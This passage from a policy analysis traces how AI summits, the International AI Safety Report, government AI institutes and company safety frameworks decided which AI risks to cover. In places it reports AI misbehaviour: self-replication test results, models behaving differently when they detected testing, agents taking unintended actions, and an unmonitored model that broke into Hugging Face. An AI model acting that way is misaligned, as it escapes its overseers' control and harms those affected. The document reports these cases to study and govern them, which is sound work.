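This criticism is fair to the 2025 edition, whose chapter on solutions is titled "Technical approaches to risk management". The rule against policy recommendations may have encouraged that emphasis, since it is easier to stay neutral about a method for testing models than about hospital staffing. The closest thing to a reply is the 2026 edition, which moves toward Dobbe's view. Its chapter is called "Risk management", and it has sections on institutional challenges and on building society's resilience to AI failures.

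*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) objects to a wider habit of equating AI safety with existential risk. It reviews the research and argues that the field has always been broader, and that a narrow image of it puts off people who could contribute.

Bengio's team involved such critics in the report. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, and Scott Singer, who co-wrote the paper by Pouget and colleagues, joined the writing group. They could influence what the report said about the risks it covered, but the list of risks still got shorter.

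### The missing American

The United States had a seat on the panel from the beginning. Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department held it for the interim report and the 2025 edition. Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department, is on the UK government's list of panel members from July 2025, so the seat was still in use six months after Donald Trump returned to office. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries on the panel in October, in the first of two short updates to the report. The United States was no longer on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose abstract gives the number of countries as 29.

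When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. The Commerce Department did not explain why. A general dislike of international bodies seems at least as likely a reason as an objection to the content. The United States had left the World Health Organization in January, and a few weeks later its delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI altogether. The narrower edition had also already dropped its sections on bias and the environment, the sections this administration was most likely to oppose.

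The American withdrawal had little effect on the text, since the report did not need American approval. But the report lost the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

### How the climate panel does it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, gives governments far more control than Bengio's report does. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people compare the UN's new AI panel to the IPCC more often than to any other body. According to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), which looks for lessons for a similar panel on drug-resistant infections, governments originally wanted the IPCC to review the science and also make recommendations, including elements for a possible climate treaty. Bengio's report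 is not allowed to make recommendations.

The IPCC's member governments agree on the outline of each report before the scientists write it. When the chapters are finished, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and have to reach a consensus on each sentence, while the scientists check that the wording still matches the chapters. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists.

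The IPCC's process is slow, and governments occasionally remove content from its summaries. A full round of reports takes five to seven years. In 2014, figures that grouped countries' emissions by income stayed in the longer report, but governments removed them from the summary.

Bengio's report would be of little use if it took much longer to produce. The interim edition took about six months. For the 2025 edition, the writers stopped collecting evidence on 5 December 2024 and published in January. In between, OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model, o3, so Bengio added a note in his own name, admitting that he hadn't expected one of the results so soon. The team then issued updates in October and November 2025 without waiting for the next edition. Most of this would have been impossible if 30 governments had to approve each line.

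Under the IPCC's procedure, the list of risks would probably look different too. A government that cared about the AI divide or the environment could have refused an outline without them, and after the Paris and New Delhi summits, several governments clearly did care. The passages on loss of control would have been more likely to be weakened, because a single determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the others agree to soften it, and the chief organiser of the Paris summit considered catastrophic risks science fiction. The chair's power kept some risks that many governments wanted to discuss out of the report, but it also protected the coverage of loss of control, which a few governments would have preferred to ignore.

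The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a design in between. An advisory council could amend the wording of the UN panel's reports by a two-thirds majority, "to encourage political buy-in". It would try to approve the final text by consensus but could fall back on a two-thirds vote, and dissenters could have their opinions noted. No single government could then block a finding, as one can at the IPCC, and a chair could not drop six risks without persuading anyone. However, a large enough majority could still vote down a finding that the scientists believed to be correct.

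## How do government AI institutes decide which risks get tested?

AI institutes can work on a risk without signatures or an agreed text, because their staff can write a test, run it on a model and report a number. Choosing what to test is therefore an agenda decision. When a risk has a standard test, people are paid to run it, ministers can compare scores across models, and officials can set a threshold. A risk without a test can appear in every strategy paper while nobody is assigned to measure it. This fits Bachrach and Baratz's account of demands that win formally but fail at the implementation stage.

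### From a minister's example to a company's report

Biological weapons show how a risk can move from a government's stated concerns to its institute's tests. In September 2023, the British government gave biosecurity as its only example of a frontier risk. Two months later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed biological and chemical science among the first things the new institute would test.

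The institute's scientists then had to turn this worry into something they could measure. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on biology and as many on chemistry, and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models did worse than the biologists in 2022, overtook them in early 2024 and have since beaten them by up to 60%.

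A model that answers questions correctly may still not be able to help someone in a laboratory, so the institute also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet. This comparison filled a gap the government had complained about in its paper for Bletchley, that no study controlled for ordinary web searches.

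The last step was to attack the safeguards meant to stop models from giving such help. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its safety report described the British institute's attempts to get round the biological safeguards.

Politicians also cite results from these tests. In September 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a figure he took from the institute's tests (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Ministers have no comparable figure for job losses or discrimination.

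But governments sometimes act on a risk without a test. In a speech the next month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. Harms like these have victims who can complain. Tests probably matter most for harms that have not happened yet, because there is little other evidence to show a sceptical minister.

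### What the British institute first promised

The founding document of November 2023 set four priorities for the institute's early evaluations: dual-use capabilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and trust, and systemic discrimination. This was broader than the scope officials had first set for the Bletchley summit.

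Societal impacts were still on the list in February 2024, when techUK (2024) named them among the areas for testing models before release. That month the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts.

The first published tests did not cover fairness or bias. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, staff tested publicly available models in April 2024 for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, safeguards and autonomy. That October, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted that analysts were already criticising the early institutes for potentially neglecting fairness and bias. The tests and the criticism both came before the institute changed its name and before Donald Trump returned to office.

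The delay may be partly because societal effects take longer to test. A tester can give a model a hacking exercise overnight, but to find out whether chatbots make people lonelier, researchers have to recruit people and wait for any effects to appear. The founding document had already suggested that some societal evaluations might use data from after a model's release. The institute did start other work on societal effects in this period. It published a study in September 2024 on whether people want AI to behave like a human, and the AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* offered outside researchers up to £200,000 to study the broader risks of deploying AI.

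Testing methods don't explain why the institute neglected bias, though. Academics had published standard tests for bias in language models years before the institute existed, and its staff could have run them as easily as a set of chemistry questions.

### A new name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change".

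Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. British officials had made a similar argument before Bletchley, when they left bias to other forums. Funding solutions is useful, but it doesn't involve testing each new frontier model for discrimination before release.

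Critics thought the change was large. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and security uses of AI. But the institute's interest in security predated the change. Security officials had advised its predecessor, and according to its founding document, only governments could run tests that required secret knowledge.

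The institute's later publications are a better guide than what the minister or his critics said. *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published after it was renamed, lists six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two cover much of what the founding document called societal impacts.

| Societal harm | In the November 2023 priorities | After the renaming |
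|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Continued, as "human influence" |
| Psychological effects | Yes | Continued, with studies of emotional dependence |
| Democracy and trust | Yes | Continued in part, with a study of voters |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Ministers excluded bias |
| Privacy | Yes | Not one of the six research areas |
| Overreliance, unstable markets, disruption to jobs | No | Added in 2025, as "societal resilience" |

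The human influence team has produced substantial work under the new name, including a study published in *Science* in December 2025 that measured how far conversations with AI changed people's political views. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

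Another study gave a more reassuring result. About 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, chatbots and web searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. The institute cautions that other studies found otherwise. Tests can therefore also make a risk look smaller, in this case one that governments had named in the Bletchley Declaration.

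The societal resilience team was new in 2025. The AI Security Institute says the team's job is to monitor how people deploy frontier AI in different settings and to give the government evidence about the risks. Both teams' subjects were still on the institute's list of research areas in mid-2026. That spring, the institute published a study on reducing sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and announced a partnership with Microsoft that included research on societal resilience.

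Britain's work on societal effects continued under other names but did not cover bias. Although the renaming made it a policy to leave bias out, the first published tests had already done so, and Kyle's claim that nothing would change was therefore closer to the truth than it sounded.

It is harder to tell whether societal work shrank as a share of the total. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and, according to its website in late 2026, over 100 technical staff. As the institute grew, its societal team could have published more every year while getting a smaller share of the budget.

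The institute has also narrowed what it counts as a societal risk. In the trends report, its staff say they look for impacts "closely coupled with capability progress, as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". This rule covers a model's ability to persuade people but not the electricity it uses. The rule suits an organisation whose main skill is testing models, but it also means that the best-equipped institute produces no figures on the environmental damage and unequal access mentioned in the Paris and New Delhi declarations.

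### Who chose, and for whom?

Ministers decided what to exclude, and the institute's staff choose projects within those limits. Staff favour risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. Ministers also give direct orders. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from.

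The reference to freedom of speech is odd because it was not one of the four priorities of 2023, so there was no need to say the institute would stop working on it. Kyle was speaking at a security conference in Munich, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris attacking censorship. The phrase may have been meant to reassure Washington, or equally to reassure British readers who suspected that "safety" meant policing what people say online. Kyle told the committee only that the change matched "public expectations".

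### Loss of control gets a score

Experts disagreed about whether loss of control was a real danger, but the institute made part of the question measurable by identifying smaller abilities a model would need. To spread across the internet, for example, a model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy itself onto new machines and keep its access to them. Staff built 50 tasks based on these steps.

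Success rates on the self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled with the later ones. The tasks are simplified, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try. The institute therefore searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming to hide their abilities. It found none, though in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

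By late 2026 loss of control was at the top of the British government's agenda. Narayan's September statement described incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In a letter published the same day at his request, the institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

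The tests were only partly responsible for this. The summer's incidents would have alarmed ministers anyway. But the institute had been studying the problem for three years, and it could give the Prime Minister a briefing that a body set up after the incidents could not have given.

Burnham's office also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget. That money is for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI, so not all of it is for the institute.

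### The models have to come from somewhere

The British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, so it relies on the goodwill of the companies and the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days.

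A short delay does little harm to a study of emotional dependence, which needs users more than unreleased models. It does much more harm to tests for cyberattack and biological weapons abilities, which aim to find a dangerous ability before the public gets it. Other people can therefore most easily interrupt the tests that are central to the institute's agenda. Models with freely downloadable weights are an exception. The institute has tested the cyber abilities of recent ones, including China's DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind the best closed models.

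Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and help to build a British industry of independent AI testers. They acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, so the choice would again rest with ministers.

### The American centre

The American institute began much smaller than the British one. Araujo and colleagues put its funding at $10 million for 2024/25 and its staff at around a dozen, while Britain had committed about £100 million and hired dozens of researchers. Like the British institute, it had no regulatory powers and concentrated on evaluations, but it put more weight on standards.

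In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, Wired reported that a new version of its agreement with outside partners had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness. The agreement instead asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It still covered bias, but the word now referred to political slant rather than unfair treatment of particular groups.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are close to the risks the first institutes had focused on under the word "safety". It also took on two tasks that had more to do with competition: assessing foreign AI systems, and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

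The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek's models that autumn reflected both sets of priorities. Its staff tested the models' security and measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. The second measurement was a test for bias, which the administration wanted even though it disliked other tests of that kind.

American testing of severe risks continued after the renaming, and by September 2026 the White House wanted American agencies to review new models before the British saw them. That request is stronger evidence of the White House's influence over the companies than of the centre's, since the centre's original powers were to test models with their developers' consent and to write voluntary standards.

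### Institutes elsewhere

Most government AI institutes test models but don't regulate them. The main exception is the European AI Office, which evaluates general-purpose models and also enforces EU law, so legislators have chosen some of the risks it covers. Araujo and colleagues report set-up funding of €46.5 million for the office.

Japan and South Korea have kept the word "safety" in their institutes' names. Japan founded its institute in February 2024 under a government council for science and technology, and assigned it to work on evaluations and fairly light standards. South Korea opened its institute later that year inside a state research institute.

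In May 2024, Singapore designated its existing Digital Trust Centre as the country's AI safety institute. Five months later, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had become similar to the British, American and Japanese institutes.

India's institute, announced in January 2025, works through universities and other partners. The government programme behind it has funded projects on reducing bias, which British ministers excluded, and on detecting deepfakes. The institute's scope is therefore broader than that of the New Delhi Declaration, which mentions neither subject.

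China is harder to compare. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the Chinese AI Safety Network had little government involvement, and they doubted whether it had its own projects. In February 2025, Chinese institutions presented a new association as the country's counterpart to the institutes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists China among the countries with institutes similar to Britain's, but that doesn't establish how much the state directs the work or which risks are tested.

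The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, has also changed its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits members that no longer agree on the word "safety" but still want to compare methods. The network's joint exercises had been about methods from the start, including how to test models in different languages.

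Britain has some influence over those methods through Inspect, the free software its institute wrote for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. Institutes can choose which risks to test with Inspect, and could use it to test for bias. But for an institute with a dozen staff, running existing tests is much less work than writing new ones, and the British institute has written more than 80 for cyberattack alone.

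## Did company safety frameworks take their lists of risks from the summits?

AI companies also test their own models, and most of the largest ones list the dangers they test for in a safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. But the first frameworks are older than the Seoul summit, and the governments there did not give companies a list of risks, so this is not a clear case of convenors setting an agenda.

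### Three frameworks before Seoul

The idea of company safety frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. The company was Anthropic, which dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023.

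Under such a policy, a company that finds a dangerous ability in a model holds the model back until the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's first version covered catastrophic misuse and models that could act autonomously.

The risks in Anthropic's policy are similar to the two the British government chose for the Bletchley summit. The government published the summit's scope about a week after Anthropic published its policy. Both documents would have taken longer than a week to write, so they were probably in preparation at the same time.

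That autumn the British government also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and it issued a paper, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The paper's practices included "responsible capability scaling", Anthropic's idea under nearly the same name. Most companies had no framework when British officials asked for one, but the officials could already point to Anthropic's as an example.

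OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattack, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind was the third company to publish a framework, four days before the Seoul summit. Its first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI.

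### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included the three that already had frameworks, other American companies such as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and companies from elsewhere, such as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver, Abu Dhabi's G42 and China's Zhipu AI. The text, published as the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has each company promise to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. In it, the company would:

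- assess the risks of its models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- refrain from developing or releasing a model at all if it could not.

The commitments do not name any severe risks, including the weapons, cyberattack and loss of control that the frameworks now focus on. Companies may base their thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use it. They should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and give examples of intolerable situations. The firmest condition is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

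The shared thresholds that ministers planned the next day did not appear in the Paris Statement, so companies carried on with their own.

Their thresholds for biological weapons show how much freedom this gave them. OpenAI asks whether a model gives meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model might stay below Meta's threshold because a competitor's model offers the same help. Google DeepMind may also take into account that other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, but at a later stage, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

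The commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Computer Weekly noted that four developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but that three of them were still not providing this access the following April, according to Politico.

### Who kept the promise

Four more companies signed just before the Paris summit: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). That made twenty signatories. Twelve of them had published a framework by the time of METR's March 2025 comparison, and the number was still twelve in December.

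METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories that had not published a safety framework: the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), Inflection AI, Mistral AI, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance instead, and Samsung.

Some companies published frameworks that left out part of what they had promised at Seoul. In its December comparison, METR looked for nine common elements. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, although the commitments allow other kinds of threshold. Eight companies gave conditions for halting a model's development and nine gave conditions for halting its release, while Cohere gave neither.

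METR is independent of the companies, but the frameworks it compares are versions of its own idea, so it may be inclined to treat those closest to its proposal as the standard. Readers can check its counts because it reproduces the passages it relies on.

### The risks companies track now

The table gives each company's own list of severe risks. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison, so they may not reflect later revisions.

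| Developer | Framework | Risks tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |
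| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| Zhipu AI | None on METR's list | – |

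Biological weapons and cyberattack each appear in eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared. Six companies listed automated AI research. Only two listed manipulation, and only two listed discrimination.

xAI and Naver both divide their risks into misuse and loss of control, the same pair that Britain chose for Bletchley. Both published after Seoul, so they may have taken the pair from the summits. They could also have taken it from the International AI Safety Report or from researchers who used similar categories.

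The best recent evidence on what Chinese companies consider dangerous is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. It lists contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. The report sorts risks into misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, effects on society and thinking, and catastrophic risks, and describes the first three as the most pressing. This list is broader than any in the table, since it includes effects on employment and education. But the report does not represent any company's position, and contributing to it did not commit anyone to holding back a model.

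### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI began tracking persuasion in December 2023, a month after governments named disinformation as a risk in the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration may have contributed to that decision, although a month is a short time to write a framework.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, with no sign that a convenor had asked it to. Governments in Paris had put disinformation back on their own list two months earlier. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion by applying its rules for how models should behave, restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. These measures might work better than a test before release, because one persuasive message matters less than a campaign that sends millions. But the framework requires OpenAI to hold back a model that crosses a threshold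 until it has adequate safeguards, and it no longer set a threshold for persuasion.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction that September, adding "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a very manipulative model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. Better measurement may have been one reason for the change.

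Law is another plausible reason. Two months earlier, the European Union had published a code of practice that lists harmful manipulation among the risks companies must assess. The British institute's large study of political persuasion may also have contributed. *Science* published it in December, but a first version had appeared online in July 2025.

OpenAI shows the effect of the law more clearly, because it now has two lists of risks. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet European and Californian requirements. This framework covers cyberattack, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own list a year earlier.

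Manipulation doesn't yet have the same status as the other three risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for those, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Even when a legislator or the chair of a code puts a risk on a company's list, the company still has to devise a test for it.

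### Automated AI research

A model that can do the work of AI researchers could bring on every other danger on the list sooner. Companies took up this risk without prompting from the summits. Google DeepMind included it in its first framework, before the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI now track it too, and OpenAI calls it "AI self-improvement". None of the five summit texts mentions it. The closest any host came to raising it was the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable leaps in capability.

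Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most exact definition. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

"Double" here means two years' progress in one. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of the models by nine. Two such years would multiply it by 81, so doubling the speed means growing 81 times in a single year, not 18. Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

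AI companies hold much of the evidence on this risk. Google DeepMind says it may judge how close its models are to the threshold partly by how much they speed up its own research. A government could ask for that information, but a summit host would have had little evidence to use in 2024.

The companies did not identify automated AI research as a risk entirely by themselves, since METR already listed it among the common thresholds in its first comparison of company policies in August 2024. But these were all companies or professional model testers. A British government institute covered the risk only in part, by testing whether a model could copy itself and obtain computing power.

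### Bias

None of the seven companies' lists in the table includes bias. It was left out from the start because the first frameworks were about catastrophes.

Anthropic leaves harms outside its safety framework to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind refers to a wider set of responsibility practices. The Seoul commitments allowed for this division, since the signatories promised separately to "prioritize research on societal risks". That promise sets no thresholds and doesn't require companies to delay a model until the research has results.

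The way companies define severity also keeps bias off their lists of risks. The severe harms in OpenAI's document for regulators include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage "arising from a single incident". A hiring tool that unfairly rejects a few people at each of ten thousand firms could do a great deal of harm without causing such an incident.

Cohere and Nvidia are the exceptions. Cohere lists outputs that lead to an "illegal discriminatory outcome", and Nvidia lists "unlawful discrimination at-scale". Both refer to what is illegal, which suggests that the companies were thinking of existing discrimination law and of customers who have to obey it. The Bletchley and Paris declarations both mentioned bias, but neither framework's wording resembles theirs.

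Bias therefore disappeared from government testing and stayed out of most company frameworks for related reasons. In September 2023, the British government first defined its job as preventing severe harm from advanced models, then left bias to others. Anthropic had done much the same a week earlier.

### New Delhi and the revisions of 2026

The Indian summit produced the second set of company pledges in the series, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of 19 February 2026. telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

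The companies made two promises. One was to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments have better evidence for policies on jobs and other issues. The other was to evaluate models in more languages and cultural settings, as reported in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Fortune (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments", but they have little in common with the promises made at Seoul. Both are voluntary, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

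Neither promise seems to have changed a safety framework. Three of the large signatories published new frameworks or revisions within about three months:

- Anthropic rewrote its policy five days after the pledge. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Now it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because a company that pauses by itself may simply leave the lead to less careful ones.
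- Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds in April, for harm that is "significant" but not yet "severe".
- OpenAI published its document for regulators in May.

None of these companies added jobs or language coverage to its list of severe risks. The Indian government hadn't asked them to, so they didn't break a promise. Tests in more languages could still improve the frameworks indirectly, for example by showing that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hindi.

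Anthropic's change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Anthropic now says it can't commit unilaterally to following what it recommends for the industry. It published its reasons, as the commitments require when a company changes its approach. Doing so may satisfy the wording of the commitments, but the change weakens their most important promise.

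In August 2026 OpenAI announced the next major revision of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two causes: an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a forthcoming model called Astra seemed close to the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires monitoring on its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing power.

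OpenAI was still applying the old framework in September, when it decided that Astra had crossed the threshold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the decision). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for its new practices. No summit declaration since Bletchley had listed cyberattack as a risk, but it was on OpenAI's list throughout and was the risk that made the company slow down.

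### Template, demand or the same experts?

The summits did not determine which risks companies put on their lists, at least after Bletchley. At the Paris and New Delhi summits, governments dropped weapons, cyberattack and loss of control in favour of energy, work and access, but the companies did not follow. All seven companies in the table that have a framework track chemical and biological weapons, and none tracks energy use, job losses or unequal access.

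The summits did affect how many companies have a framework. Google DeepMind was the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, so the other nine came later. All nine had published by March 2025. It is hard to see why companies as different as Naver, G42 and Amazon would have done so in the same ten months without a deadline, though some of the nine might have published anyway as the idea spread and customers began to ask about it. The number of companies with a framework then stayed the same for the rest of the year, after the Paris summit had passed and France had declined to seek new commitments.

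The companies also had a template that was meant to be copied. Anthropic (2026) says that risk governance should be "exportable". OpenAI credits METR with the original proposal, and METR's *Published company policies* now offers draft frameworks for companies to adapt. The Seoul commitments follow the template closely, with thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop. Britain and South Korea persuaded thirteen companies to promise to adopt a practice that three others had already adopted.

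The overlap between their advisers is the most convincing explanation for why the British government and Anthropic identified such similar risks within a week of each other in 2023. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Centre, whose founder, Paul Christiano, sat on the advisory board of the British Taskforce. Yoshua Bengio also sat on the board, before chairing the International AI Safety Report. The Seoul ministers described loss of control using the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", which METR's researchers had used for their own tests the year before.

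The circle extends beyond Britain and America. The World Internet Conference report has three leaders, including Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote RUSI's critical commentary on Paris. A footnote on the intellectual background of Google DeepMind's current framework cites the 2023 British paper, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the industry's Frontier Model Forum.

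Overlapping membership is weaker evidence than a draft with someone's comments on it, because experts who know each other can still disagree. The overlap also doesn't explain the nine later frameworks, since a company in Seoul or Abu Dhabi could meet a deadline without knowing Christiano. The content of the lists probably came mostly from the shared experts, and the summits were probably the main reason the lists spread to more companies.

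Companies now also bring proposals to governments. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, almost the same demand as OpenAI's title. Burnham and OpenAI may have coordinated, or both may have been reacting to the same incidents that summer.

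People outside this circle have had few ways to change the lists. The signatories at Seoul promised to explain "how, if at all," civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company that consults nobody can keep the promise by saying so. The GovAI commentary similarly complains that, in the latest version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company may involve outsiders as needed, without specifying when, in what role or with what information.

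## How did the lists of risks enter law in Europe and the United States?

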